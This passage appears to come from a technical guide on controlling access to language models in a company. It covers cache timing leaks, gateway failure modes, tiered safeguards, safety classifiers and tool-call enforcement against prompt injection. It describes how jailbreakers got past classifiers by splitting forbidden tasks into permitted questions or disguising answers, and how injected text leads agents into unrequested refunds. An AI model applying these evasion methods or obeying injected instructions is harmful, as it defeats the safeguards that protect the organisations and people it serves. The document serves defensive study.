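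In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. A "victim" account sent a prompt, then an "attacker" account sent one with the same first 95%, and the researchers measured the time to the first token. They compared 250 such timings with 250 for entirely new prompts and counted a difference only if a result that extreme would have a probability below one in 100 million without caching.

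Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model. OpenAI did so for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. For its chat model GPT-4o mini, OpenAI shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 Haiku. After the researchers told the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

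A year later, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) repeated the test on one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, and found no cache sharing between accounts that called the models directly. This is an improvement at Fireworks, where Gu and colleagues had found a cache shared by all customers. OpenAI's result is less informative because Fahey tested GPT-4o mini, which had already passed this test in 2024, rather than the embedding model.

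The isolation failed when Fahey sent the requests through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. OpenRouter called the providers with its own credentials, so they treated all its users as one organisation:

- At Groq, the responses include a count of cached tokens, and every sample that reported one showed that the attacker had hit the victim's cache.
- Fireworks doesn't report such a count, but the average time to the first token fell from 428 to 386 milliseconds, a clear difference over 250 pairs.
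- At OpenAI, only 4.8% of the attacker's requests hit the cache. This is far below the 50% that Fahey had set as the threshold for detection, so counting OpenAI as a positive result is generous. Still, hits on thousands of random letters are hard to explain without some sharing.

The sharing disappeared when each user supplied their own provider credentials. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report, but the paper mentions no fix.

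Ana's company has the same arrangement on a smaller scale, because its gateway calls the provider with one key for all staff. An engineer could send the general model a prompt that begins like an HR template for redundancy letters, and a fast response would suggest that HR had used the template recently. Gu and colleagues consider sharing within an organisation a slight risk because its owner decides who belongs to it, but control over membership does little to protect a company whose members have different access rights.

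The attack is difficult because the guess must match from the first token, including any standing instructions that the application adds, and the attacker needs many measurements to rule out network delays. Fahey gave the attacker the first 3,891 tokens of a 4,096-token prompt and didn't reconstruct an unknown prompt. Repeated guesses could in principle recover a prompt piece by piece, but the more realistic danger for a company is that someone confirms a suspicion about what a prompt contains.

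Removing the cached-token count from responses helps only a little, because the timing difference remains. A separate provider account for each group should prevent the leak if the provider isolates accounts properly, but HR then loses the savings from prompts that other groups have already sent. OpenAI also offers a setting that influences which cache server handles a request, but Fahey points out that two groups can still end up on the same server.

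A response cache is more dangerous because it stores the whole answer. Suppose someone in finance asks about a supplier's payment terms and the gateway saves the answer under only the text of the question. An engineer who asks the same question could then get the saved answer without the request reaching the HR-finance model. The gateway must check access before it looks in the cache, and save each answer under the model and the caller's group as well as the question. If answers depend on documents that only some members of a group may read, separating the cache by group is not enough.

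### When the decision point is down

If the gateway can't reach its decision point, it can fail closed and refuse every request, or fail open and let every request through. Failing closed would leave the whole company without its models during an outage, while failing open would give engineers access to the HR-finance model and let someone gain access by causing an outage.

The gateway can also keep a copy of the last known rules and use it for a limited time, such as 15 minutes. Most employees then won't notice a short outage. But someone who lost a right just before the outage may keep it until the copy expires, much as Ana kept her HR rights until her token expired.

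In LiteLLM, some checks fail closed and others fail open. If LiteLLM can't look up a caller's rights to a fallback model, it skips the fallback, so this check fails closed. The overall spending limit fails open if the gateway runs without a database, and the only sign is a warning in the log at startup. Administrators can turn on a stricter mode for budgets, in which the gateway returns an error if it can't verify the caller's spending.

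This difference is reasonable because an hour of unlimited spending usually does less harm than an hour of exposed salary records. For the same reason, Ana's company could let the general model fail open to anyone with a valid token and make the HR-finance model fail closed.

### Letting a language model decide

In *LLMAC*, Zisad and Hasan (2026) propose replacing the rules with a language model. Their model, also called LLMAC, is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, a small open model. It receives the user, action, resource and circumstances, and returns a decision with an explanation in plain English. One model could then combine roles, attributes and ownership, and an administrator wouldn't have to write a rule for every situation.

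Zisad and Hasan tested LLMAC on a homework system with seven policies. For example, only the author may replace a piece of homework, and only before submitting it, and grading requires at least two reviews. They used a program to generate 10,000 artificial requests and work out the correct decision for each from the policies, and used a tenth of this data for training. LLMAC reached 98.5% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for an ABAC baseline and 14.5% for RBAC.

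The comparison understates what ABAC can do. The baseline got every grading request wrong, but an ABAC rule can check the number of reviews as easily as it checks a department. The program that labelled the data applied all seven policies, so fixed rules would score 100% by definition.

The test may also have been much too easy. A program that allowed every upload and refused everything else would match LLMAC's overall scores exactly if the test had 200 requests and the only ones that should be allowed were 26 uploads, which anyone may make, and three replacements. It would have 98.5% accuracy (197 correct decisions), 99.1% average precision and 94.8% average recall. In the paper's sample decisions, LLMAC likewise allows the upload and refuses the other six requests. LLMAC may have learned more than this, but the published scores are no evidence that it learned the conditions for grading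 or review.

Even if the 98.5% held up in practice, it would be a poor result for access control, because the model would make 900 wrong decisions an hour at the 60,000 requests an hour in the earlier example. An administrator can correct a faulty rule and know that it will then work the same way every time, but correcting a model means retraining it or changing its instructions, either of which may alter other decisions. The explanation is also generated text, so an auditor can't treat it as a record of what caused the decision.

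Zisad and Hasan acknowledge that the model is slower than a rule engine and leave prompt injection to future work. That is a serious omission for an access control system, because a caller who can influence any text in the request, such as a file name, could try to use that text to make the model grant access.

Language models may be more useful for preparing access rules than for deciding access requests. Zisad and Hasan cite several projects that use them to turn written policies into formal rules. An administrator can review and test such a rule before it takes effect, and an ordinary decision point can then apply it.

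### When endpoint control is enough

Controlling access to the endpoint is enough when everyone allowed to call a model is also allowed to have everything they could get from it. The company's general model meets this condition if it was trained only on public data and has no access to tools or internal documents. A model trained on engineering manuals also meets it if only engineers can call it and all of them are allowed to read all the manuals.

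The condition must also hold for everything connected to the model. If someone connects the payroll lookup to the general model, controlling who can call the model is no longer enough to control what callers can get, even though the endpoint rules haven't changed.

The company can refuse engineers access to the HR-finance model, because they should get nothing from it. But Ana may see the HR records and not the supplier contracts, so neither granting nor refusing her access works. The company could train separate HR and finance models and give each department access to its own. It would then have to maintain two models, and neither could answer a question that needs both sets of records, such as how a pay rise would affect next year's budget.

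## Giving different groups different capabilities of the same model

A company can also let two groups call the same model but limit what one of them gets from it. Suppose a security team in the engineering department tests the company's own software for weaknesses and needs the general model to write attack code. Nobody in HR or finance needs this. Endpoint rules can't express the difference, because everyone calls the same model. The company can instead assign each account to a tier and apply different safeguards to each tier. A request would then go like this:

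1. The gateway verifies the caller's token and looks up the account's tier.
2. An input classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, estimates whether the request asks for something outside the tier.
3. The model receives the request, with standing instructions for that tier if the company has written any.
4. An output classifier checks the answer while the model generates it, and can stop it partway.
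5. The gateway logs the account, the tier, the classifiers' scores and the outcome.

The classifiers in steps 2 and 4 would let attack code through for the security team. A user's tier has to come from the account record, because anyone can type that they are an authorised tester. The model is a poor judge of such claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its newest models reports that they accept unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5 did.

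### Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone but blocks risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted people and organisations.

The difference between the tiers is large. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off wrote a full working exploit (code that uses a flaw to make a program do what the attacker wants) in 245 of 250 attempts. Opus 5 did so in 131.

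Fable 5.1's cyber block has two stages. A probe, a very small classifier, screens all traffic by reading the model's activations (the numbers it computes while it processes text). It sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers a blocked request. In biology, the replacement is Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. A user who is blocked by mistake therefore usually still gets an answer, though a weaker one. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. It bases this on the classifiers' consistent blocking in its cyber tests and doesn't publish separate scores for Fable 5.1.

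The probe reads the model's computation without changing it, but only whoever runs the model can install one. Ana's company rents its general model, so its own gateway can filter only text.

Standing instructions are another layer outside the weights that can change a model's behavior. Without them, 94.67% of Fable 5.1's responses to harmful test requests were harmless. Adding the standing instructions from Anthropic's chat application raised that to 99.53%, but also raised refusals of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects from zero to 0.34%.

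In a post on the previous version, Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited use (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use (such as debugging). Penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission, is high-risk dual use. Anthropic says that whether such work is legitimate or harmful depends on who does it and under what authorisation. The text of a request can't establish either, so Anthropic blocks such requests until it can better limit access to people it trusts. It also blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin".

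Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, but not compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code. The type of file is therefore a clue to who is asking, though a weak one for open-source software, whose code anyone can download. Anthropic reports an average of about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in its coding tool than with Fable 5's earlier safeguards, and this policy change accounts for part of that reduction.

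Mythos 5.1 is open only to a set of US organisations for now. Life scientists can get it through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government and which has enrolled its first participants. The Cyber Verification Program, for defensive security work, currently gives members other Claude models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos-class models soon.

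### Daybreak and trained refusals

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced two tiers of Daybreak, its programme for security professionals (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the external filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives teams whose authorised work includes advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or simulated attacks access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with further training. Individuals and organisations can apply for either tier. OpenAI verifies their identity, requires legal attestations and monitors their use.

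OpenAI tested how often each version responded to requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits:

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with outside filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference here because the model's training still led it to refuse. A gatekeeper can only withhold what a model would otherwise do, so it can't restore behavior that training has suppressed. OpenAI had to train a second set of weights, which makes Daybreak Red an example of endpoint control over a different model. OpenAI ran the test itself, and the results provide little evidence about the ordinary defensive work Blue is meant for.

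GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, combines trained refusals, outside classifiers and later analysis of suspicious use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The generally available version refuses "advanced cybersecurity tasks", according to Fortune (2026), but a small group of testers gets those functions first. An earlier Fortune article (2026) reports that OpenAI will widen access through Daybreak Blue once it is confident that Astra has "the right calibration".

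According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is also trained to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as high risk. The flag comes from OpenAI's assessment of the account, while the stricter behaviour comes from the model's weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for users under 18, with limits in both the model's training and the systems around it. Ana's company could get the same effect by adding a flag at its gateway only if the model's developer had trained the model to respond to that flag.

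| Restriction | Where it is | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1's cyber and biology blocks | probe and classifier around the weights | membership of a verification programme |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's screening of cyber requests | outside classifiers | Daybreak Blue |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals | training | a different model, through Daybreak Red |
| Astra's stricter limits for risky accounts | training | OpenAI's flag on the account |

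A provider's tiers don't automatically match a company's groups. If Ana's company got approval for its security team and made the approved key the only one in its gateway, everyone in HR and finance would also get the reduced safeguards. The gateway needs a separate deployment for the approved key, with its own access rule, and must never use that deployment as a fallback for the ordinary one.

### How well the classifiers work

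Anthropic modelled Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers on its earlier work against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, describes training classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. The researchers can cover a new threat by changing the constitution and generating more examples. One classifier checked the input and another checked the output as the model generated it. The system refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased computation by 23%.

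In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter the parts of a forbidden request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that wasn't given the question. They replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together, but this increased the safeguards' compute use by 50%. To reduce it, they added a first classifier that needed less compute and passed only suspicious exchanges to the more demanding one. In the final version, a probe does the first screening and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

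Testers looked for a universal jailbreak in each system, a single strategy that works on most or all forbidden questions in a field. They had eight target questions about such weapons. Language models graded the answers, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

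| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the lower cost. If the older design still added 23% to the cost of running a model, the final design would add less than 1%.

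Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the improvement is smaller when measured against their own version of the older design, which refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. These rates include both correct and mistaken refusals, although nearly all must be mistaken if prohibited requests are rare.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that worked on all eight questions. But at the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced only 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If each query had the same independent chance of success, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time even at that rate. Experts outside the test programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers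 in sequence, though only with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

Even an accurate classifier mostly blocks legitimate requests if prohibited ones are rare. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are prohibited. The classifier catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others:

- It blocks 95 prohibited requests and misses 5.
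- It also blocks 0.5% of the 999,900 legitimate requests, or about 5,000.
- Of roughly 5,095 blocks, about 98% are mistaken.

Catching all 100 would barely change that share, because it depends mainly on the number of wrongful blocks. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.05% of legitimate requests, it would make 500 mistaken blocks and 95 correct ones, so 84% of blocks would still be mistaken. For half of all blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block only about one legitimate request in 10,500. An operator who suspended accounts after a single block would suspend mostly innocent users.

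Mistaken blocks don't fall evenly on all users. Security professionals ask about the same things as attackers, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Suppose vetted security teams send 20,000 of the million requests and account for 4,000 of the 5,000 mistaken blocks. The table shows what happens if the operator exempts them:

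| Setting | Prohibited requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same classifier for everyone | 5 | 5,000 | 98% |
| Vetted teams exempt, none of them misuses the model | 5 | 1,000 | 91% |
| Vetted teams exempt, 5 of the 100 prohibited requests come from them | about 10 | 1,000 | 92% |

Exempting these teams removes four-fifths of the mistaken blocks. If mistaken blocks had been spread evenly over all requests, the exemption would have removed only 100. The operator should therefore exempt the groups whose legitimate work most resembles misuse. It can then use a wider safety margin for everyone else, since few of them need the blocked functions.

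With the exemption, five prohibited requests from a stolen account or a dishonest employee double the number that get through, as the last row shows. Attackers also have more reason to steal a vetted account than an ordinary one. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September.

The operator can also keep the classifier running for vetted teams but have it record requests without blocking them. Reviewers would have to find about five real cases among some 4,000 false alarms, so they would need to look for accounts with repeated or related flags. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it plans to start introducing this autumn, customers will store the data in their own cloud and by default do any human review themselves. Ana's company would then have to review its own security team, preferably with a reviewer from outside it.

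### What theory says about filters

Better classifiers can reduce these errors, but two theoretical papers argue that no filter can eliminate them. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that judge a text by its meaning. Models can write programs, and a classic result in computer science is that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave in a given way. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, and a filter that must decide whether any program is harmful faces the same problem.

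The result depends on the strong assumptions that programs can be arbitrarily complex and that the filter must be right about all of them. It would not apply to a filter that blocked all program code, but such a filter would wrongly refuse many requests. The result also does not predict how often a filter will fail on ordinary requests.

The paper's other argument matters more in practice and doesn't depend on undecidability. A user can split a forbidden task into questions with permitted answers, then combine the answers. Suppose the HR-finance model may tell managers a department's total pay but nobody's individual salary. A manager asks for the total for all ten people in a team, which is $820,000, and then for the nine who work in the main office, which is $745,000. Both totals are permitted, but the difference, $75,000, is the tenth person's salary. A filter that examines each answer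 separately won't block either one, because neither contains that salary.

In a similar external test, Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. In ten sessions, the testers split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, without telling the model the target or the purpose. Six sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got a working exploit with the help of a second, less capable model. In three of those four, the second model assembled the exploit from Fable 5.1's permitted answers. The safeguards did block requests that stated the goal.

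OpenAI's monitoring now covers more context for high-risk users, which should make split requests easier to detect. But a provider can't monitor what a user does with another company's model.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) describe a different limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They assume that the filter has less computing power than the model, which is usually true in practice because filters have to be inexpensive to run. They also rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, including that some puzzles can't be solved in less than a certain amount of computing time. A prompt can hide a harmful request inside such a puzzle. The model has enough time to solve it, but the filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

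Ball and colleagues prove that models exist for which no efficient input filter works, and they prove a comparable result for output filters in one setting. They don't prove that every commercial model has this weakness or that attackers can easily exploit it. The input-filter result doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, but such a filter could cost as much to run as the model. The result also doesn't apply to probes in one respect, because a probe uses the results of the model's own computation. This is a reason to prefer probes where the operator can install them, but it doesn't prove that they are secure.

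### Making misuse expensive

Defenders of filters can accept these proofs and reply that a filter only has to make misuse take more effort than it is worth. The test results partly support this. Testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal jailbreaks for the older classifiers, and the only one found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

Getting past a filter can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two methods of disguise that had worked against the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. The researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

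Using several layers makes the restrictions even harder to evade if the layers fail in different cases. Two filters that each miss 5% of prohibited requests would together miss only 0.25% if their errors were independent. In practice, a request that gets past one often gets past the other. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's verdicts agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' verdicts agreed with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked best.

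The difficulty of finding a jailbreak offers less protection once someone has found one, because others can reuse it. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity therefore covers how easily an attacker can obtain a technique and turn it into an attack, as well as how much it adds to the attacker's abilities and how many tasks it works for.

The argument also depends on what the filter protects. Building a weapon takes many correct steps, so a method that ruins half the answers is a serious handicap. But the tenth employee's salary is a single number, and the manager got it with two ordinary questions and no loss of accuracy.

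## Controlling which tools a model may use for a user

Tool calls are easier to control than text answers, because a gateway can check each structured request against the user's permissions before the tool runs. A text filter has to estimate what an answer will let someone do.

### Hiding tools and checking calls

An agent's software first requests a list of the available tools, with each tool's name, description and expected inputs, and adds it to the model's context. The gatekeeper can therefore enforce rights at two points:

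1. When the agent requests the list, the gatekeeper leaves out the tools that the user may not use. Ana's list contains the payroll lookup but not the refund system or the code repository.
2. When the model requests a call, the gatekeeper checks the user's right to that tool again before forwarding the call.

The second check is necessary because a model can request a tool that was never on its list, either by making up a plausible name or by following an injected instruction. Ana's rights can also change after her agent has fetched the list. Without the first check, the model would waste steps on calls that the gatekeeper refuses, and every user's agent could read the descriptions of all the tools. The description of a tool for drafting redundancy notices, for example, might reveal a plan that HR hasn't announced.

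### The confused deputy

Both checks must use the rights of the person making the request. Suppose Ana's company has one assistant for HR and finance, and the assistant has its own account in the refund system. Ana isn't allowed to issue refunds, but she can get one for a customer who has complained by asking the assistant, without stealing a password or forging a token. The assistant calls the refund tool, and the refund system accepts the call because the assistant's account is allowed to issue refunds.

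The assistant is a confused deputy, a program led to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The problem is older than language models. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone app that has no permission to read the phone's location but gets the location through the settings app, which has that permission.

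The remedy is to check each call against both Ana's rights and the assistant's. A single delegated token can identify both of them. Ana has no right to issue refunds, so the gatekeeper blocks the call, even though the assistant could make it for someone in finance.

This check doesn't help when the user has permission to take the action. If Marco in finance has the assistant read a customer's complaint, a hidden instruction in the complaint could lead the assistant to issue a refund Marco never asked for. The check would allow the refund because Marco and the assistant both have permission to issue one.

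### Telling the model which tools to use

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared only telling the model which tools are allowed with using a proxy that makes both checks. The test used 507 tools from services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, each labelled with a domain such as payments or analytics. Uppala wrote 200 tasks that pushed an agent in one domain towards a tool in another. Fifty named the forbidden operation, 50 only implied it, 50 claimed special authority, and 50 began with a permitted step and added a forbidden one.

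Three models did every task under three conditions. In the first, they had between 71 and 182 tools to choose from and no guidance. In the second, they had the same tools and a prompt that listed the permitted ones and prohibited all others. In the third, the proxy gave them only the permitted tools. The table shows how often they selected a forbidden tool:

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Behind the proxy |
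|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The paper's abstract attributes the rates in the first column to models explicitly told not to use the tools, but the results show that these models had no such instructions. The first column therefore doesn't measure disobedience. One task is to charge a customer's card, and a model that doesn't know of any restriction has good reason to pick a payment tool.

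The second column is the fairer test, and no model reached zero there either. Claims of authority worked especially well on Haiku. Without guidance, it selected a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks, including one in which someone claiming to be the CFO told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. The allowlist reduced the rate to 22%.

Even Llama's 4% is too high for access control, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. If each version had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 versions would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

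### What the zero means

The proxy's design guarantees the result of zero. The proxy removed the forbidden tools before the models chose, and the second check would have blocked an invented name. The guarantee holds for any model, provided that the tool labels and roles are correct, nobody has forged a token and every call passes through the proxy.

The other rates are less certain. Uppala forced the models to call a tool in every task, so a model that would have declined had to pick one. The models were also small. Qwen and Llama have about 7 and 8 billion weights, and Haiku is at the small end of Anthropic's range, although the paper calls it a frontier model. Larger models may follow an allowlist better.

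Uppala also ran a test in which the models could choose to call no tool. It had 140 legitimate requests and 100 that the permitted tools couldn't fulfil:

| Model | Legitimate requests completed, allowlist | Legitimate requests completed, proxy | No tool called for impossible requests, allowlist | No tool called for impossible requests, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.7% | 48.6% | 35% | 86% |
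| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 82.1% | 13% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 18.6% | 99% | 99% |

Haiku almost never called a tool for an impossible request, with or without the proxy. Much of its 11.5% in the main test may therefore come from the forced choice, though these 100 requests may also have been less manipulative than those in the main test.

Behind the proxy, Qwen completed 17 fewer of the 140 legitimate requests than with the allowlist. The proxy refused none of the models' permitted calls, so the loss must come from how Qwen chose from the shorter list. There were also far more requests for which Qwen called no tool, so it may have become too reluctant to use them. Uppala cautions against attributing such differences to the proxy itself, but the requests would go uncompleted whatever the cause, so a company should test its own model with each group's list.

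By contrast, Llama called a tool for 71 of the 100 impossible requests, even behind the proxy. Hiding a tool doesn't ensure that the model stops acting on the request. For example, a model without a refund tool might use a permitted email tool to promise the customer a refund.

The proxy's own processing took a median of 1.5 milliseconds and less than 4.5 milliseconds for 99% of requests. These figures are for fetching the tool list on a single machine and exclude network delays and the second check.

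The proxy also chooses tools by the agent's role, so two employees who share an agent get the same tools. This is a gap for a company like Ana's. Unless the token also contains Ana's group and the proxy checks it, she could still use the shared assistant as a confused deputy to reach tools her group may not use.

### One refund with an amount limit

Rules about which tools a user may call don't limit how the user uses them. If Marco may issue refunds, he can send $50,000 to the wrong person without breaking those rules. The gatekeeper also needs rules about the arguments, which are the values in the call, such as the refund's amount and recipient.

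*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Forbid rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. Some rules are fixed for the whole company. A language model writes the others for each task from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside data.

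Suppose Marco tells the assistant to refund $180 on order 7731. The two sets of rules could look like this:

```
Company:  forbid issue_refund when amount > 500
Task:     allow  issue_refund when order == "7731" and amount <= 180
```

The company has to write its limit as a forbid rule. When the company's rules don't decide a call, Progent uses the task's rules, which the language model wrote. A company rule that only allowed refunds up to $500 would therefore leave larger refunds to the task's rules. The limit also has to be in the units the refund tool expects. If the tool expects cents, a limit of 500 means $5.

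The assistant then reads the customer's complaint, which contains hidden instructions:

- It requests $180 for order 7731. The company's rule doesn't apply and the task's rule allows the call, so the refund goes through.
- An injected instruction leads it to request $4,800 for the same order. The company's rule forbids this.
- Another leads it to request $450 for order 9902. The amount is below the company's limit, but no rule allows a refund on that order, so Progent blocks the call by default.

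After a refusal, Progent tells the agent why, so that it can continue with Marco's task.

Some tasks need more rights partway through, for example when Marco asks the assistant to do whatever is on a list in his email. The language model can then propose new rules after reading a tool's result, but an injected instruction may influence the proposal. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions always implies another. If the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't, Progent applies them automatically. A change that allows something more, such as refunds on order 9902, needs approval. Only 6% of changes in the tests needed approval.

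Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while some tool results contain injected instructions. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers automatically approved every request for more rights to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. The researchers left out two attack tasks they considered outside Progent's scope and corrected the results of a third by hand.

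*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that Progent lowered success on legitimate tasks only slightly without an attack, from 79.4% to 76.3%, and raised it from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack. The effect depends on the tasks, however. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a success rate with Progent of 93.7% on one benchmark and 69.2% on another.

### Rules about earlier calls

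The rule for Marco's task allows a refund of $180 on order 7731 any number of times. If the assistant retries after a network error, or an injected instruction makes it repeat the call, the rule allows each refund, so three calls would refund $540. The language model might remove this permission after the first refund, but nothing guarantees that it will.

A rule about the sequence of calls would add up earlier refunds on the order and refuse any new refund that would take the total above $180. To apply it, the gatekeeper has to keep a record of the refunds it has allowed. It also has to reserve each amount before forwarding the call, or two simultaneous requests could both pass and together exceed the limit.

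Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a gatekeeper for such rules, which they first called PCAS and now call FORGE. It records every message, tool call and result as an event, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Its rules can then refer to this history. A rule for refunds could look like this, where ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

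```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- Refund(a), Tainted(a), not Approved(a).
```

The first line marks untrusted input, such as the customer's complaint. The second marks everything that depends on a marked event, however many steps later. The third blocks a marked refund unless someone has approved it.

Such rules can improve an agent's work. In a test with simulated airline customers, the success rate across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% because FORGE blocked tool calls that broke the airline's rules and the agent could correct itself. The Gemini model's success rate fell slightly, however. In the retail part of the test, the rules tracked how the customer had originally paid, which a refund system needs to know to avoid sending money to a different card.

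Tracking where data came from can also block a lot of legitimate work. A model's output may depend on anything in its context, so FORGE links it to every message the model received. Everything the assistant does after reading a complaint is therefore marked as depending on that complaint. Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo. The stricter set refused any consequential call once the context contained untrusted text, and the agent completed only 33.2% of legitimate tasks. The other set checked whether the user had asked for the action and where its target had come from. Under those rules the agent completed 62.5%, compared with 83.7% without FORGE.

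### Labels and separate models

SEAgent, Ji and colleagues' system, uses attributes instead of detailed histories. An administrator labels each tool with what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive it is and whether its output is trustworthy. A rule then forbids a path, such as from an untrusted outside source to a sensitive tool that changes something. One rule can cover hundreds of tools, but it would stop Marco from paying a genuine invoice that the assistant had read through an untrusted tool.

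None of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against SEAgent, compared with 39.1% against the unprotected agent. This result depends on correct labels and on rules that cover the attack, because SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule. In one test of ordinary tool use, average correctness fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, which the researchers call modest, but on tasks with two tools it fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. The researchers didn't enforce any rules in their test of several cooperating agents, so that test doesn't measure how the rules affect performance.

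CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how the agent works. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes the procedure:

1. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program.
2. A second model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but can't change the plan.
3. An interpreter runs the program and attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it.
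4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and these records.

If Marco asks for a refund of the amount in a customer's email, a hidden instruction can't add a second refund to the plan, but it can still change the amount. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in a smart home. The owner asked the agent to let in her daughter, whose ID was in a recent message, and an attacker's text in the message replaced the ID with the attacker's own. The plan was correct, but the agent gave the attacker access.

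The policy in step 4 is supposed to catch this, for example by requiring the refund amount to come from the order database. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without policy checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

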